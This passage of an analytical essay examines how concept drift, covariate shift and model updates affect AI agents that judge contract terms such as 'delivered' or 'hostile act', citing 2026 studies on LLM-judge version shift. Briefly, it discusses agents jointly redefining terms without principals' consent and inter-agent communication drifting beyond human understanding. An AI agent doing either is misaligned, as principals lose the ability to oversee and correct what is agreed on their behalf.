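| Honest couriers | 280 | 266 (95%) | 160 | 152 (95%) |
| Dishonest couriers | 20 | 4 (20%) | 140 | 28 (20%) |
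| All couriers | 300 | 270 (90%) | 300 | 180 (60%) |

A judge that sees only the photo faces real drift. If the file also shows which kind of courier took the photo, the same events are covariate shift, because the probabilities for each kind of courier, 95% and 20%, stay the same and only the mix of couriers has changed. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) state formally that a variable c turns the change into covariate shift if P(y | x, c) is the same before and after. Their example is a model that predicts heart disease from obesity and then fails on former smokers, who are often thin but at high risk. Once smoking history is recorded, the relation between features and disease is stable. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) reproduces the effect between two US states by leaving education out of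 a model's features, and suggests adding the missing feature to correct it.

Conversely, the seller's growth in the suburbs was a covariate shift only because the file distinguished photos from signatures. If the file had recorded only "carrier reports delivery", the probability of delivery given that report would have dropped from 97.2% to 93.6%, which is real drift. Whether drift is real or virtual therefore depends on which features the parties record, and the same events can be real drift for one party and virtual drift for another with a fuller file. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) builds this into a drift detector meant to ignore any change that a chosen context variable can explain. With the courier as the context variable, the detector should not report the bad hiring as drift.

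The cause of drift seems to be a better guide than a change in P(Y|X) to whether the term itself has changed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift that can both change P(Y|X). In target drift, the process that produces the label changes, as when "delivered" is given a new definition. In confounder drift, a variable that influences both the features and the label becomes more or less common, as with the bad hiring. But Barboza and colleagues also point out that if nobody observes the confounder, the data alone can't establish that the label-producing process stayed the same.

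Estimation makes this even harder. In their simulations, they fitted a simple model to each window of 200 cases and compared its predictions with those of a model fitted to the original data. The comparison showed a change in P(Y|X) even when they had changed only the distribution of the inputs, probably because a simple model fits different lines to different sets of cases.

Recording more features also has its limits. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), which calls a change in P(Y|X) "label shift", notes that adding a marker for the domain or task can convert such a change into covariate shift. In the extreme case, one could add the date. P(Y | X, date) never changes, so all real drift would vanish, but this would not help the agreement, because nobody in March could have checked how reliable a June photo would be. A feature helps an agreement only if cases from the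 time of signing already show how the label depends on it. The courier's name meets this condition for couriers who worked there then, but not for new ones, and real drift returns if an honest courier starts cheating.

If the parties can't record the courier, they can ask at signing why a photo might mislead. Srivastava and colleagues similarly asked crowd workers for additional reasons why certain features went with certain labels. They used the answers to train models to cope with changes in the mix of the missing variable, without needing to observe it later. Accuracy improved by 5–10% on recognizing rotated digits and by 1.5–5% on data about police stops. A buyer and seller could do a similar calculation by hand. With the figures above, delivery is at least 80% likely when there is a photo, as long as honest couriers take at least 80% of the photos.

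### Does real drift break the term?

The argument that it does goes like this:

1. At signing, the parties agreed what verdict each kind of evidence would get. A photo, for instance, would count as delivery.
2. They accepted photos because photos went with something they cared about, namely that the parcel had arrived.
3. After real drift, photos go with arrival less often.
4. If the judge goes on accepting photos, it will be wrong more often. If it stops, it departs from the agreed verdicts.
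5. A term has broken if its verdicts depart from the agreed ones or no longer track what the parties cared about.

So the term breaks whatever the judge does.

Real drift does not always break an agreed term. If the chance that a photo means the goods arrived falls from 90% to 85%, that is real drift, but the photo still meets an agreed standard of 80%. The judge may also be able to ask for more evidence instead of accepting or rejecting the photo. If it knows which couriers are honest, it can accept their photos and reject the rest, although this changes the terms if the parties never agreed to take the courier into account. The parties may also not have cared about arrival. Under Article 31 of the CISG, for example, handing over the container that later sank was enough to count as delivery. A contract could similarly use a photo to mark when the risk passes to the buyer. The buyer would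 then bear any increase in losses after that point, and the term would still hold.

The argument is weaker if the parties agreed only on the word "delivered", because then they had no agreed verdicts to depart from. Each agent responds to the faked photos at its own pace. The buyer's agent, which receives the complaints, may stop accepting photos in May while the seller's agent still accepts them in July. Neither has broken the agreement, but they now disagree about who owes what.

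A frozen classifier always gives the agreed verdicts, so only the other half of the dilemma applies. It accepts a photo at 60% just as it did at 90%. It no longer serves its purpose if the parties adopted it as a stand-in for arrival, but it still does if they adopted it as the definition of "delivered", although in that case the buyer made a poor bargain.

Decided cases that rest on photos can no longer serve as precedents. A change in the definition is easier to contain. Lamaakal's method traces which stored records depended on the altered part of a rule and re-examines only those. On a benchmark that included financial and cybersecurity data, it reprocessed 14.7% of the records and reached 92.3% accuracy. Parties who had noted why each parcel counted as delivered could do much the same after agreeing on a rule for lockers, reopening only the cases that depended on where the courier left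 the parcel.

The argument reverses when the contract names an evaluator whose verdict is final. Suppose the evaluator keeps accepting photos as fakes multiply. Its verdict is the label, so a photo still always gets "delivered" and P(Y|X) hasn't changed, even though 120 of the 300 parcels never arrived. If the operator installs a stricter model, P(Y|X) changes sharply, but the agreement allows it. Neither event breaks the term as written. Many buyers would be dismayed by this, but their complaint would be about the contract they signed.

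### When both agents drift together

Suppose both agents would have said at signing that a parcel in a locker was not delivered, but a year later both say it was. Their disagreement rate stays at zero, as it does when two agents switch to the same new model on the same day.

Joint drift breaks a term for any principal who would reject the new meaning, even if the term still works smoothly between the agents. Human traders do sometimes change an arrangement by practice, and if buyer and seller are both happy with lockers, there is no reason to object. But the agents act for other people. A buyer who can't walk to the locker never consented to the change, and agreement between two programs isn't evidence that he did. The stakes are higher with a non-aggression pledge. If the agents on both sides come to treat warning shots as routine, they will agree about what counts as a hostile act, but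 a captain who is fired at may still consider the shot hostile. Because the agents never disagree, nobody has a reason to look for the drift, and it will probably go unnoticed unless someone compares their current verdicts with those at signing.

Some evidence suggests that agents' use of words is unsettled. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, studied MoltBook, a forum for AI agents, over eight weeks. They represented each word by a vector based on the words around it, and measured how far the vectors moved from one week to the next. The average distance was 0.226, compared with 0.120 on Reddit and 0.111 (from month to month) on PTT, a Taiwanese forum. But how far a word moved in one week did little to predict how far it moved in the next, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the agents keep generating text afresh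 from fixed models instead of building up conventions. A change of topic could also move the vectors, so the study doesn't show agents jointly redefining a term. Others do worry about that possibility. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, examine several failures, including communication between agents that drifts until humans can't understand it.

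### Changes that both parties call corrections

*PrionNER* (2026), a set of labelled texts on prion disease, at first did not label "brain" as an anatomical location, but its final guideline does. The meaning of "anatomical location" hadn't changed; the annotators had overlooked something. A judge can improve in the same way. Suppose the model in use at signing couldn't read house numbers and accepted photos of the wrong door, while its successor can read them and rejects those photos. The verdict on the same file has changed, but both parties may well say that the new verdict is what they meant all along. In Lamaakal's notation, f has moved closer to an unchanged Q.

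This suggests that a change is a correction if it brings the judge closer to the definition the parties had at signing, and a revision if it changes that definition. But parties rarely write out their definition in full, and whoever gains from a change will be tempted to call it a correction. Mamaev and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers who replace one set of labels with another tend to present the new set as an improvement. They also tested a revision that the Crowd Counting Consortium, a data provider, made to its definition of a protest. The 2024 definition excludes labour strikes, which another coding scheme explicitly includes. Replacing the 2021 definition with this one lowered the share of texts that the models counted as protests by 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points. Whether that made the count more accurate depends on what one wants to count.

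Sepsis is a harder case, because doctors may have had excellent medical reasons for the new criteria. But if an insurer had promised under the old criteria to pay for every sepsis patient, switching to the new ones would change which patients it paid for. Even if the new criteria were medically better, they would change what the insurer had agreed to.

Asking both parties for consent is therefore safer than presuming it, preferably before either knows which parcels will fail. Once they agree, they still have to decide what happens to old cases. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* recommends a procedure for converting data from the old standard to the new one, and the *PrionNER* annotators applied their final guideline throughout. Texts are easy to relabel, but relabelling a parcel may mean clawing back a payment, so a buyer and seller could reasonably agree to correct only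 future verdicts.

### Inside one system or between two?

The blogger normalphd, in *Silent Semantic Drift*, would reject any comparison with concept drift. In the post's example, one agent orders "the standard concentration" of a chemical from another. Each agent looks up "standard" in its own catalogue, both confirm, and the wrong goods arrive three weeks later. For normalphd, concept drift is a statistical change inside one system, whereas this failure arises in conversation between two systems and can happen without either agent changing.

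The definition of real drift compares two conditional distributions, which don't have to come from one system at two times. They can be the buyer's agent's P(verdict|X) and the seller's. Webb and colleagues write their measure of drift as a distance between two times, but explain that it is really a distance between the concepts at those times. For Butler and colleagues, the "environment" that differs may be a hospital or a date. Widmer and Kubat's opening example of a hidden context is a difference between places, since mild weather means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa. The catalogue is also a hidden context. If the order states which catalogue it refers to, both agents will look up the same concentration.

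Differences between agents can also start as changes over time. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) found that one industrial platform did not ensure that agents used the same version of its definitions. One agent could be using version 1 of the list of workstations while another used version 2.

The two kinds of difference fit into one inequality. Let d be the share of a fixed set of cases on which two judges give different verdicts, and let A and B be the two agents, at signing (0) and later (t). Then

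d(Aₜ, Bₜ) ≤ d(Aₜ, A₀) + d(A₀, B₀) + d(B₀, Bₜ)

If the agents disagreed on 2% of the cases at signing and each has since changed its verdict on 3%, they now disagree on at most 8%. In joint drift, their current disagreement is zero although both have changed. In the case of the two catalogues, the whole disagreement comes from d(A₀, B₀), the disagreement at signing. Here normalphd has a point, because comparing each agent only with its own past will never reveal that term. Having both agents classify the same cases before they sign will reveal it.

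## How model updates change verdicts on the same cases

Several experiments from 2026 directly measure how far a judge's judgments move from its earlier ones, d(Aₜ, A₀), when someone updates the model behind it. The inequality does not give this distance. The researchers keep the cases and instructions fixed, replace one version of a language model with another, and count the verdicts or scores that change. In one experiment, two versions of the same model gave opposite verdicts on more than half of the cases.

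### How often a judge disagrees with itself

A language model may give two different verdicts on the same file even without an update, so some of the changes seen after an update would have happened anyway. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare the same pairs of chatbot answers ten times each. Each model's version was fixed, and its temperature, the setting that adds randomness to its output, was zero. Two runs on the same pair still disagreed 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark, and 9.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. Ayyagari did not test the cause, but suspects the way cloud platforms batch and route requests.

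The noise is concentrated in a minority of cases. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times for 87.5% of the comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which makes the overall disagreement rate about 5%. If a parcel's file falls in that minority, the losing party has a good chance of winning on a second run. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) found the same problem in a setting closer to contracts. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, they put 500 hard legal questions from real cases to older models such as GPT-4o, which sometimes named a different winner when asked the identical question again.

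A frozen language model is less dependable than a frozen rule about signatures and GPS positions. Two parties running the same version of a judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro could disagree on about 5% of their cases from the first day, unless they agree to use the result of a single run.

### Stricter versions of Claude Opus and Gemini

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the conference announced its decisions. Each model rated papers from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and Guo counted a 3 or a 4 as acceptance. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 62%, while Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 10%. The newer version rejected 95 papers that the older one had accepted, and accepted none that the older one had rejected. On 60 papers,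 Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%, again including none that the older model had rejected.

Noise can't explain this. Guo ran each of these four versions again on a smaller sample of 22 to 24 papers, and one to five papers per version got a different verdict. With both Gemini models, some of those papers moved up.

If two agents had both used Opus 4.6 at signing and only one had since switched to Opus 5.5, they would now disagree on 52% of such papers. Most of the fall in acceptances came in two abrupt steps, from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 and from 4.8 to 5. On the smaller sample, the acceptance rate was 82% for Opus 4.6, 46% for 4.7, 54% for 4.8, 17% for 5 and 12% for 5.5.

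Rewording the instructions did not remove the gap. In one test, Guo told the models that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and asked them to rate accordingly. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Two parties who write a standard into the judge's prompt can't assume that the next version will apply it the same way.

The two versions agreed much better about which papers were stronger. Guo also asked each model to estimate a paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73, although the acceptance rates differed by 44 points. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5, so the update disturbed the ranking somewhat. Part of the change came from a higher threshold, as Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to papers it placed above roughly the 42nd percentile, and Opus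 5.5 to papers it placed above the 52nd. In the Gemini line, the threshold hardly moved (from the 60th percentile to the 62nd), but the newer model placed the median paper at percentile 56.5 instead of 75.

Human reviewers gave a 3 or a 4 in 31% of their reviews of the smaller sample. By that standard, Opus 4.6 was far too generous and Opus 5.5 is too harsh, so the new strictness is an overcorrection. Guo has registered tests of how well the models' ratings and rankings match the conference's decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

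### Finding faults and weighing them

A reviewer first looks for faults and then turns them into a rating. To find out which step had changed, Guo removed every score and recommendation from the critiques that two versions had written, and had each version rate both sets of critiques without seeing the papers. For the Gemini pair, on 24 papers, the acceptance rates were:

| | Rated by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Rated by Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
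|---|---|---|
| Critiques by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 54% |
| Critiques by Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 2% | 6% |

Swapping in the newer critiques lowers the rate by 54 points with one scorer and 48 with the other, for an average of 51, which Guo calls the critique term. Swapping the scorer makes almost no difference. The rate falls 2 points on the older critiques and rises 4 on the newer ones, for a scorer term of +1.

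The remainder is the verdict term. In its original reviews, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 79% of the papers, which is 23 points more than when it rated its own critiques. Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 8%, only 2 points more. The older model had been more generous than its own criticisms warranted, and the newer one mostly was not, which accounts for another −21 points. The three terms add up to the whole fall from 79% to 8%:

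−51 + 1 − 21 = −71

For the two Opus versions on 79 papers, the critique term was −35 points, the verdict term −30 and the scorer term +14. The scorer term is hard to interpret because it changed sign, to −14, on the 22 papers where Guo also showed the scorer the paper itself. The critique term is more robust. It was again −35 when GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from another company, did the scoring, and −24 after the critiques were rewritten to keep each technical point but remove the evaluative wording. A typical rewritten critique from Opus 5.5 listed 27 weaknesses, compared with 12 from Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these lists against the text of 30 papers and judged that the text supported 83% of the weaknesses from Opus 5.5 and 87% from Opus 4.6. The newer version therefore seems to have found or mentioned more real faults, rather than inventing them.

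A model update could change an AI agent's verdicts on parcels even if the contract fixes the rule for rejecting them. For example, the contract might require the agent to reject any parcel whose file has three or more discrepancies. If the new version detects smudged labels and missing timestamps that the old one ignored, it will reject more parcels under the same rule.

### Newer versions can also be more lenient

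Anyone who concluded from Guo's results that updates make judges stricter would often be wrong. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Portuguese-language student essays on the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's ENEM exam, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Five pairs of models allowed a comparison between an older and a newer version:

| Change of judge | Average change in score |
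|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and two consecutive Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions. A common check on such judges, the correlation of their scores with human scores, would have missed much of this, because it was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve judges while their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Repeating the scoring and averaging the results makes a judge's scores steadier but leaves them just as far from the human ones on average.

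Freezing the version avoids these shifts only while that version remains available. The provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 halfway through the study, so Sunkavalli could not use it for the second set of essays. Parties who name a hosted model as their judge could lose it mid-contract.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive releases of the MiniMax model on choices between two answers and found no reliable change in accuracy. Individual verdicts can still change when average accuracy does not. If a new version corrects 10% of the old verdicts and makes another 10% wrong, its accuracy stays the same, but a fifth of the cases have a different outcome.

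### Origin, order and resolution

An average can hide such exchanges, so it helps to know what an update has done to a judge's scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge of version v by the formula

sᵥ(x) = gᵥ(wᵥ · z(x) + bᵥ)

Here z(x) is a list of assessments of case x on several criteria, wᵥ is the weight the judge gives to each criterion, and bᵥ is a constant. The function gᵥ turns the total into a score, and a higher total gives a higher score. An update can change b, w or g.

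Suppose a judge of deliveries marks photo clarity and the closeness of the GPS position out of ten each, adds the marks, and passes any parcel with at least 12. Parcel A gets 8 and 5, so it passes with 13. Parcel B gets 4 and 7, so it fails with 11.

If b falls by 2, the origin moves. A now scores 11 and B scores 9, so both fail. But A still scores higher than B, and lowering the pass mark to 10 restores all the old verdicts.

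If the judge instead halves the weight on the photo and gives the GPS position a weight of 1.5, A and B swap order. A scores 4 + 7.5 = 11.5 and fails, while B scores 2 + 10.5 = 12.5 and passes. No pass mark can restore the old verdicts, because any pass mark that lets A through also lets B through. The new scores also can't be calculated from the old ones. A parcel with 9 for the photo and 3 for the GPS position used to score 12, as did one with 3 and 9, but now they score 9 and 15.

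Zhang and Yang prove this in general. If the cases are varied enough, an increasing function can convert every old score into the new one only if the new weights are a positive multiple of the old. Otherwise, trading some of one criterion for another, such as photo clarity for GPS accuracy here, can leave the old score the same and raise the new one. Some pairs of cases must then switch order in the ranking.

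Lastly, g may become so flat that almost every parcel gets the same score, say 12, and the judge can no longer distinguish between them. Those parcels all pass at the current pass mark, but they would all fail if it were 12.5.

### Three updates of open models

Zhang and Yang tested this on 348 research proposals, which they drew from machine-learning conference submissions and kept unchanged. They used three pairs of models with downloadable weights, so they could be sure that each version stayed exactly the same. The main results for the larger pool of proposals were:

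| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change, in standard deviations | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter (may be zero) | 0.45 more lenient |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Pairs of proposals with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |

The Qwen update mainly moved the origin of the scoring scale, making the model more lenient towards weak, middling and strong proposals alike. Zhang and Yang attribute only about 12 percentage points of the 37% turnover in the top group to the update; two runs of the same Qwen version already changed 24% to 29% of that group. The size of the score shift varied between proposals, and a straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones accounted for less than 8% of that variation.

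Gemma's average score barely changed after the update, but its ranking of the proposals changed a great deal. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, and these shifts largely cancelled out in the average. Turnover was 35 points higher than between reruns. Zhang and Yang tried to correct for the update with a conversion fitted on 40 proposals, but it predicted the new scores less accurately than the unadjusted old scores did.

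After the update, Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a justification specific to each one. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, its counts separated flawed proposals from sound ones better than its predecessor's did. It failed when it had to turn its assessment into a number. The 59% turnover is less reliable than the 93% figure, because when most proposals tie, the top 30% depends on how one breaks the ties. In another comparison in the paper, turnover was between 34% and 52% for the three pairs, and Mistral's exceeded that of reruns by 14 points.

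The newer versions may have judged differently because they knew more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, and their analysis rules out an effect of 0.143 or more. Lists of general facts unrelated to the proposal narrowed it by 0.11 to 0.17, so the format of the lists probably mattered more than their content. The lists about the proposals covered only about 5% of the problems that human reviewers had identified, so lists written by experts might do better.

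### What the parties can do

When an update shifts all of a model's scores by the same amount, borderline cases flip in one direction and clear cases keep their verdicts. The parties can recalibrate by having the new model score cases whose verdicts they agreed on at signing, then moving the pass mark until it reproduces those verdicts. Zhang and Yang tried something similar with two versions of a commercial model, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The newer version was stricter, and at a fixed pass mark the two disagreed on 33% of 220 proposals. An adjustment based on 48 other proposals reduced the disagreement to 19%.

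Recalibration works better for averages than for single cases. Sunkavalli found that recalibrating Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 human-scored essays almost eliminated the 133-point drop. But recalibration was much less successful at correcting pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before recalibration. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. A buyer and a seller who only care about the monthly total might accept that error rate, but a seller with one expensive parcel would not.

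As another remedy, Guo let each version accept the top 30% of papers by its own ranking. Agreement rose from 57% to 83% of papers between the two Opus versions, and from 45% to 83% between the two Gemini versions. A fixed quota suits a conference with a limited number of places. In a delivery contract, it would make the verdict on one parcel depend on the evidence for all the others, and 70% of parcels would fail even if they all arrived.

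If an update has changed how the model ranks cases, the parties have to rejudge the open cases or keep the old version. Moving the pass mark would only change which of the misranked cases get the wrong verdict. The parties may also miss the problem because, as with Gemma, the overall pass rate can stay about the same while careful sellers lose payments and careless ones gain them.

A judge that has lost its resolution should not decide any cases, because its verdict of "delivered" no longer distinguishes one parcel from another. Changing the instructions may help. Paraphrasing the same rubric restored part of the spread in Mistral's scores, though they stayed much more bunched than its predecessor's. Zhang and Yang suggest running an audit of about 200 calls before the new version decides real cases, to find out which kind of change has occurred. Guo recommends a method by Li that uses a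 fixed set of human-labelled cases to tell whether the judge itself has drifted.

All of these remedies are easier if the judge gives a score as well as a verdict. A verdict of "delivered" or "not delivered" alone doesn't show how close the decision was, so there is no pass mark to adjust.

### From papers and essays to parcels and attacks

None of these experiments concerned deliveries or hostile acts. The closest study is probably *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026), in which five models applied the written rules of Polymarket, a betting site, to 259 disputed events. The models differed in how often they matched the official rulings and in how consistent they were over three runs, but the study did not compare model versions.

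*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared model versions on a task that resembles applying an agreed term. The models assigned each passage one of four grades of relevance to a search query. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with human labels from 56% to 36% under one set of instructions and raised it from 39% to 45% under another. Between two versions of Gemini Flash Lite, agreement rose from 47% to 54%, but the newer version mislabelled 5.7% of the passages that� the older one had labelled correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls such a case a "negative flip". Flips from wrong to right also matter for an agreed term, because a seller whose parcel used to pass loses money even if the new verdict is correct. The seven-point rise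 means that at least 7% of the passages flipped in this direction.

The distinction between origin, order and resolution should carry over to deliveries, as should the limits of recalibration, because both depend on how a judge combines several criteria into one score, not on anything specific to research papers. Updates also seem likely to change some verdicts in directions nobody can predict, since this held for papers, proposals and essays, and for models from several companies. Verdicts should also vary between reruns, at least for borderline files, since this noise appears in both legal questions and comparisons of chatbot answers.

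The sizes and directions of these shifts may not carry over to other tasks. On 48 pieces of computer code, the new Mistral version that had given nearly every proposal the same score still told sound code from faulty code, and Qwen's shift towards leniency almost disappeared. A fall of 52 points also requires many borderline cases, and a conference has plenty of papers that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Most parcels have a signature or a matching GPS position, so a somewhat stricter judge would change few of those verdicts and mainly affect parcels left behind hedges. "Hostile act" is more like peer review, because whoever applies the term has to weigh all the circumstances. In a tense border area many encounters may be borderline, so an update to a patrol's agent could change a large share of its verdicts at once.

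## Covariate shift: when the mix of cases changes

A covariate shift, such as the seller's growth in the suburbs, can make two agents disagree more often even if neither updates its model, because it changes the mix of cases they classify.

An agreed term arguably survives such a shift, since evidence that met the agreed standard before still meets it afterwards. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* includes in its definition of virtual drift the condition that all past cases keep their original classification. Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2021), in *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts*, likewise note that the true boundary between the classes does not move.

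This argument applies only to individual files of kinds the parties had already seen. An agreement can fail in other ways even if every earlier classification still holds.

### The disagreement rate is an average

Suppose the buyer's agent and the seller's agent each run a frozen classifier. They disagree on 0.5% of the parcels that a courier hands to a person, and on 40% of those he leaves unattended, perhaps because only the buyer's agent wants the photo to show a house number. If u is the share of parcels left unattended, the disagreement rate is

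D = 0.005(1 − u) + 0.40u

At signing, couriers leave 2% of parcels unattended, and the agents disagree on 1.3% of all parcels. Later the share is 30%, and they disagree on 12.4%. For every thousand parcels:

| | At signing | Disputed | Later | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handed to a person | 980 | 4.9 | 700 | 3.5 |
| Left unattended | 20 | 8 | 300 | 120 |
| All parcels | 1,000 | 12.9 | 1,000 | 123.5 |

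Neither agent has changed how it classifies any given parcel. But if the contract lets either party reopen the terms once disagreement exceeds 5%, the seller's growing sales in the suburbs will trigger that clause as soon as 11.4% of parcels are unattended.

The average can also hide a real change. Suppose the agents' disagreement on unattended parcels rises from 40% to 60%, while the share of such parcels falls from 2% to 1%. The overall disagreement rate drops from 1.3% to 1.1%. Parties who want to know whether their judges have diverged should therefore compare them separately on each kind of parcel, or weight each kind by its share at signing when calculating the overall rate.

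They can also work out in advance how much damage a change in the mix could do. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, define a "discrepancy distance" between two mixes of cases. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the largest difference between the two mixes in the disagreement rate of any pair of classifiers in some family. If the share of unattended parcels rises by 28 points and nothing else about the mix changes, the disagreement rate of any pair of frozen classifiers can change by at most 28 points. A pair reaches that limit only if it always agrees on one kind of parcel and never on the other. The disagreement rate between the two agents here changed by 11 points. The distance can be calculated from the files without any labels. It can be zero even when the mix has changed, for instance if the seller switches from brown boxes to white ones and no classifier in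 the family uses colour.

### Did the agreement break?

One could say that the agreement broke when disputes rose tenfold, or that it had never covered unattended parcels. The agents disagreed on 40% of those parcels from the first day, about as often as two judges that each passed 72% of them at random. Unattended parcels already accounted for 8 of the 13 disputes per thousand at signing, but that was too few for anyone to bother about. On the second view, the parties agreed on what "delivered" means when somebody takes the parcel, but used the same word for the rest without agreeing on its meaning.

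The seller might reply that both sides knew some parcels would end up on doorsteps and signed anyway. They may have considered a few disputes acceptable. That was a bargain, but it no longer works at 120 disputes per thousand. Webb and colleagues cite a similar point by Tsymbal about learners, that when a type of case becomes more frequent, classifying it accurately may matter more.

The seller is right about the bargain, but "never covered" seems to describe the term better. It also points to the right fix, which is to add a rule for unattended parcels. The parties could have written that rule at signing, and adding it now doesn't require them to find out which agent changed or restore an earlier meaning.

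A rise in cyber operations could likewise cause more disputes over what counts as a "hostile act". Suppose two states' patrol agents disagree on 0.5% of encounters between ships, where the question is usually whether someone fired or rammed, and on 40% of intrusions into computer networks. Under the US definition, they would have to decide whether malware that blinds a radar for an hour is a use of force, and whether stealing a port's fuel schedule impedes the mission. If intrusions rise from 2% to 30% of incidents, disputes rise from about 13 to 124 in every thousand incidents, by the same arithmetic as for parcels. The consequences are worse than for parcels, because a dispute over one parcel costs somebody the price of that parcel, whereas a single incident that A's agent classifies as hostile releases A from its whole pledge. The pledge was therefore already fragile at 13 disputes per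 thousand, before the mix changed.

### Retraining on the new mix

A party that sees many more unattended parcels will be tempted to retrain its judge on recent files. The retrained judge may reach different verdicts even though P(Y|X) is the same as before. Whether it does depends partly on the type of model.

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, asked when drift makes a new model necessary. By "necessary" they mean that no single model in the chosen family comes close to the best achievable performance in both periods. They prove that for one kind of family, a new model is necessary exactly when there is real drift. The models in this family must output probabilities, must be flexible enough to approximate any continuous pattern, and must be scored by squared error. (The published proof has "virtual drift" in places where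 the argument is about real drift.)

The reason is that the average squared error of a model h splits into two parts. Writing p(X) for the true probability P(Y=1|X),

E[(h(X) − Y)²] = E[(h(X) − p(X))²] + E[p(X)(1 − p(X))]

The second part is noise that no model can remove. A flexible model can reduce the first part almost to zero by predicting the right probability for each kind of evidence separately. Those predictions are equally good however common each kind of evidence is, so a covariate shift gives no reason to change them.

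A model too simple to fit every case, such as a straight line, fits common cases at the expense of rare ones, so the best fit changes when rare cases become common. Suppose a judge looks only at the distance between a photo's GPS position and the buyer's door, which is always 0, 10 or 20 metres. The chance of delivery at those distances stays fixed at 100%, 90% and 20%. The judge fits a straight line to past deliveries by least squares and passes a parcel if the line predicts at least an 80% chance of delivery.

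| Distance | True chance of delivery | Share of parcels at signing | Line at signing | Share of parcels later | Line after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 100% | 49% | 102% | 35% | 110% |
| 10 m | 90% | 49% | 86% | 35% | 71% |
| 20 m | 20% | 2% | 70% | 30% | 31% |

A straight line can go above 100%. At signing, the line crosses 80% at 13.7 metres. After retraining, it crosses at 7.6 metres, so every parcel at 10 metres now fails, although its chance of having arrived is still 90%. A decision tree, which can store a separate figure for each distance, would keep 100%, 90% and 20% whatever the mix.

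Hinder and colleagues give a more drastic example, a square divided into four quarters, with the top right and bottom left positive. At first, cases come only from the left half, and a horizontal line through the middle separates them perfectly, with the positives below it. Later, cases come only from the right half, where the positives are above the line, so the same line works only if its two labels are swapped. The rule for the whole square never changed, but no straight line can represent it. They conclude that virtual drift alone can make a new model necessary for linear regression and for support vector machines, a common type of classifier. It can't make one necessary for decision trees, for nearest-neighbour methods (which copy the labels of the most similar stored cases) or for a type of neural network called an RBF network.

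"New model" is a finer notion here than "new verdicts", since a model's probabilities can need correcting without any parcel crossing the pass mark.

The theorem also concerns the best model in a family, which training on a few hundred files may not produce. Hinder and colleagues tested eight types of model on eleven datasets. Virtual drift between training and testing reduced accuracy in almost every combination of model and dataset, and decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods were also affected. When they trained on the old and new mixes together, those two types gained the most from the extra data, while a linear support vector machine gained nothing. A party that insists on retraining a flexible judge should therefore keep the old files in the training set. If it trains on recent files alone, little prevents the judge from changing how it classifies kinds of parcel that have become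 rare, and the other party will find out only when one of those parcels turns up.

### Cases nobody had seen

Unattended parcels existed at signing but were rare. *A Practical Guide* calls this "zoom-in" virtual drift: cases become concentrated in a region that previously had few, revealing that the model had learned only a rough version of the boundary there. The parties could have discovered the problem at signing if they had compared enough verdicts. A comparison of 200 parcels would have included about four unattended ones, with a 13% chance of no dispute among those four.

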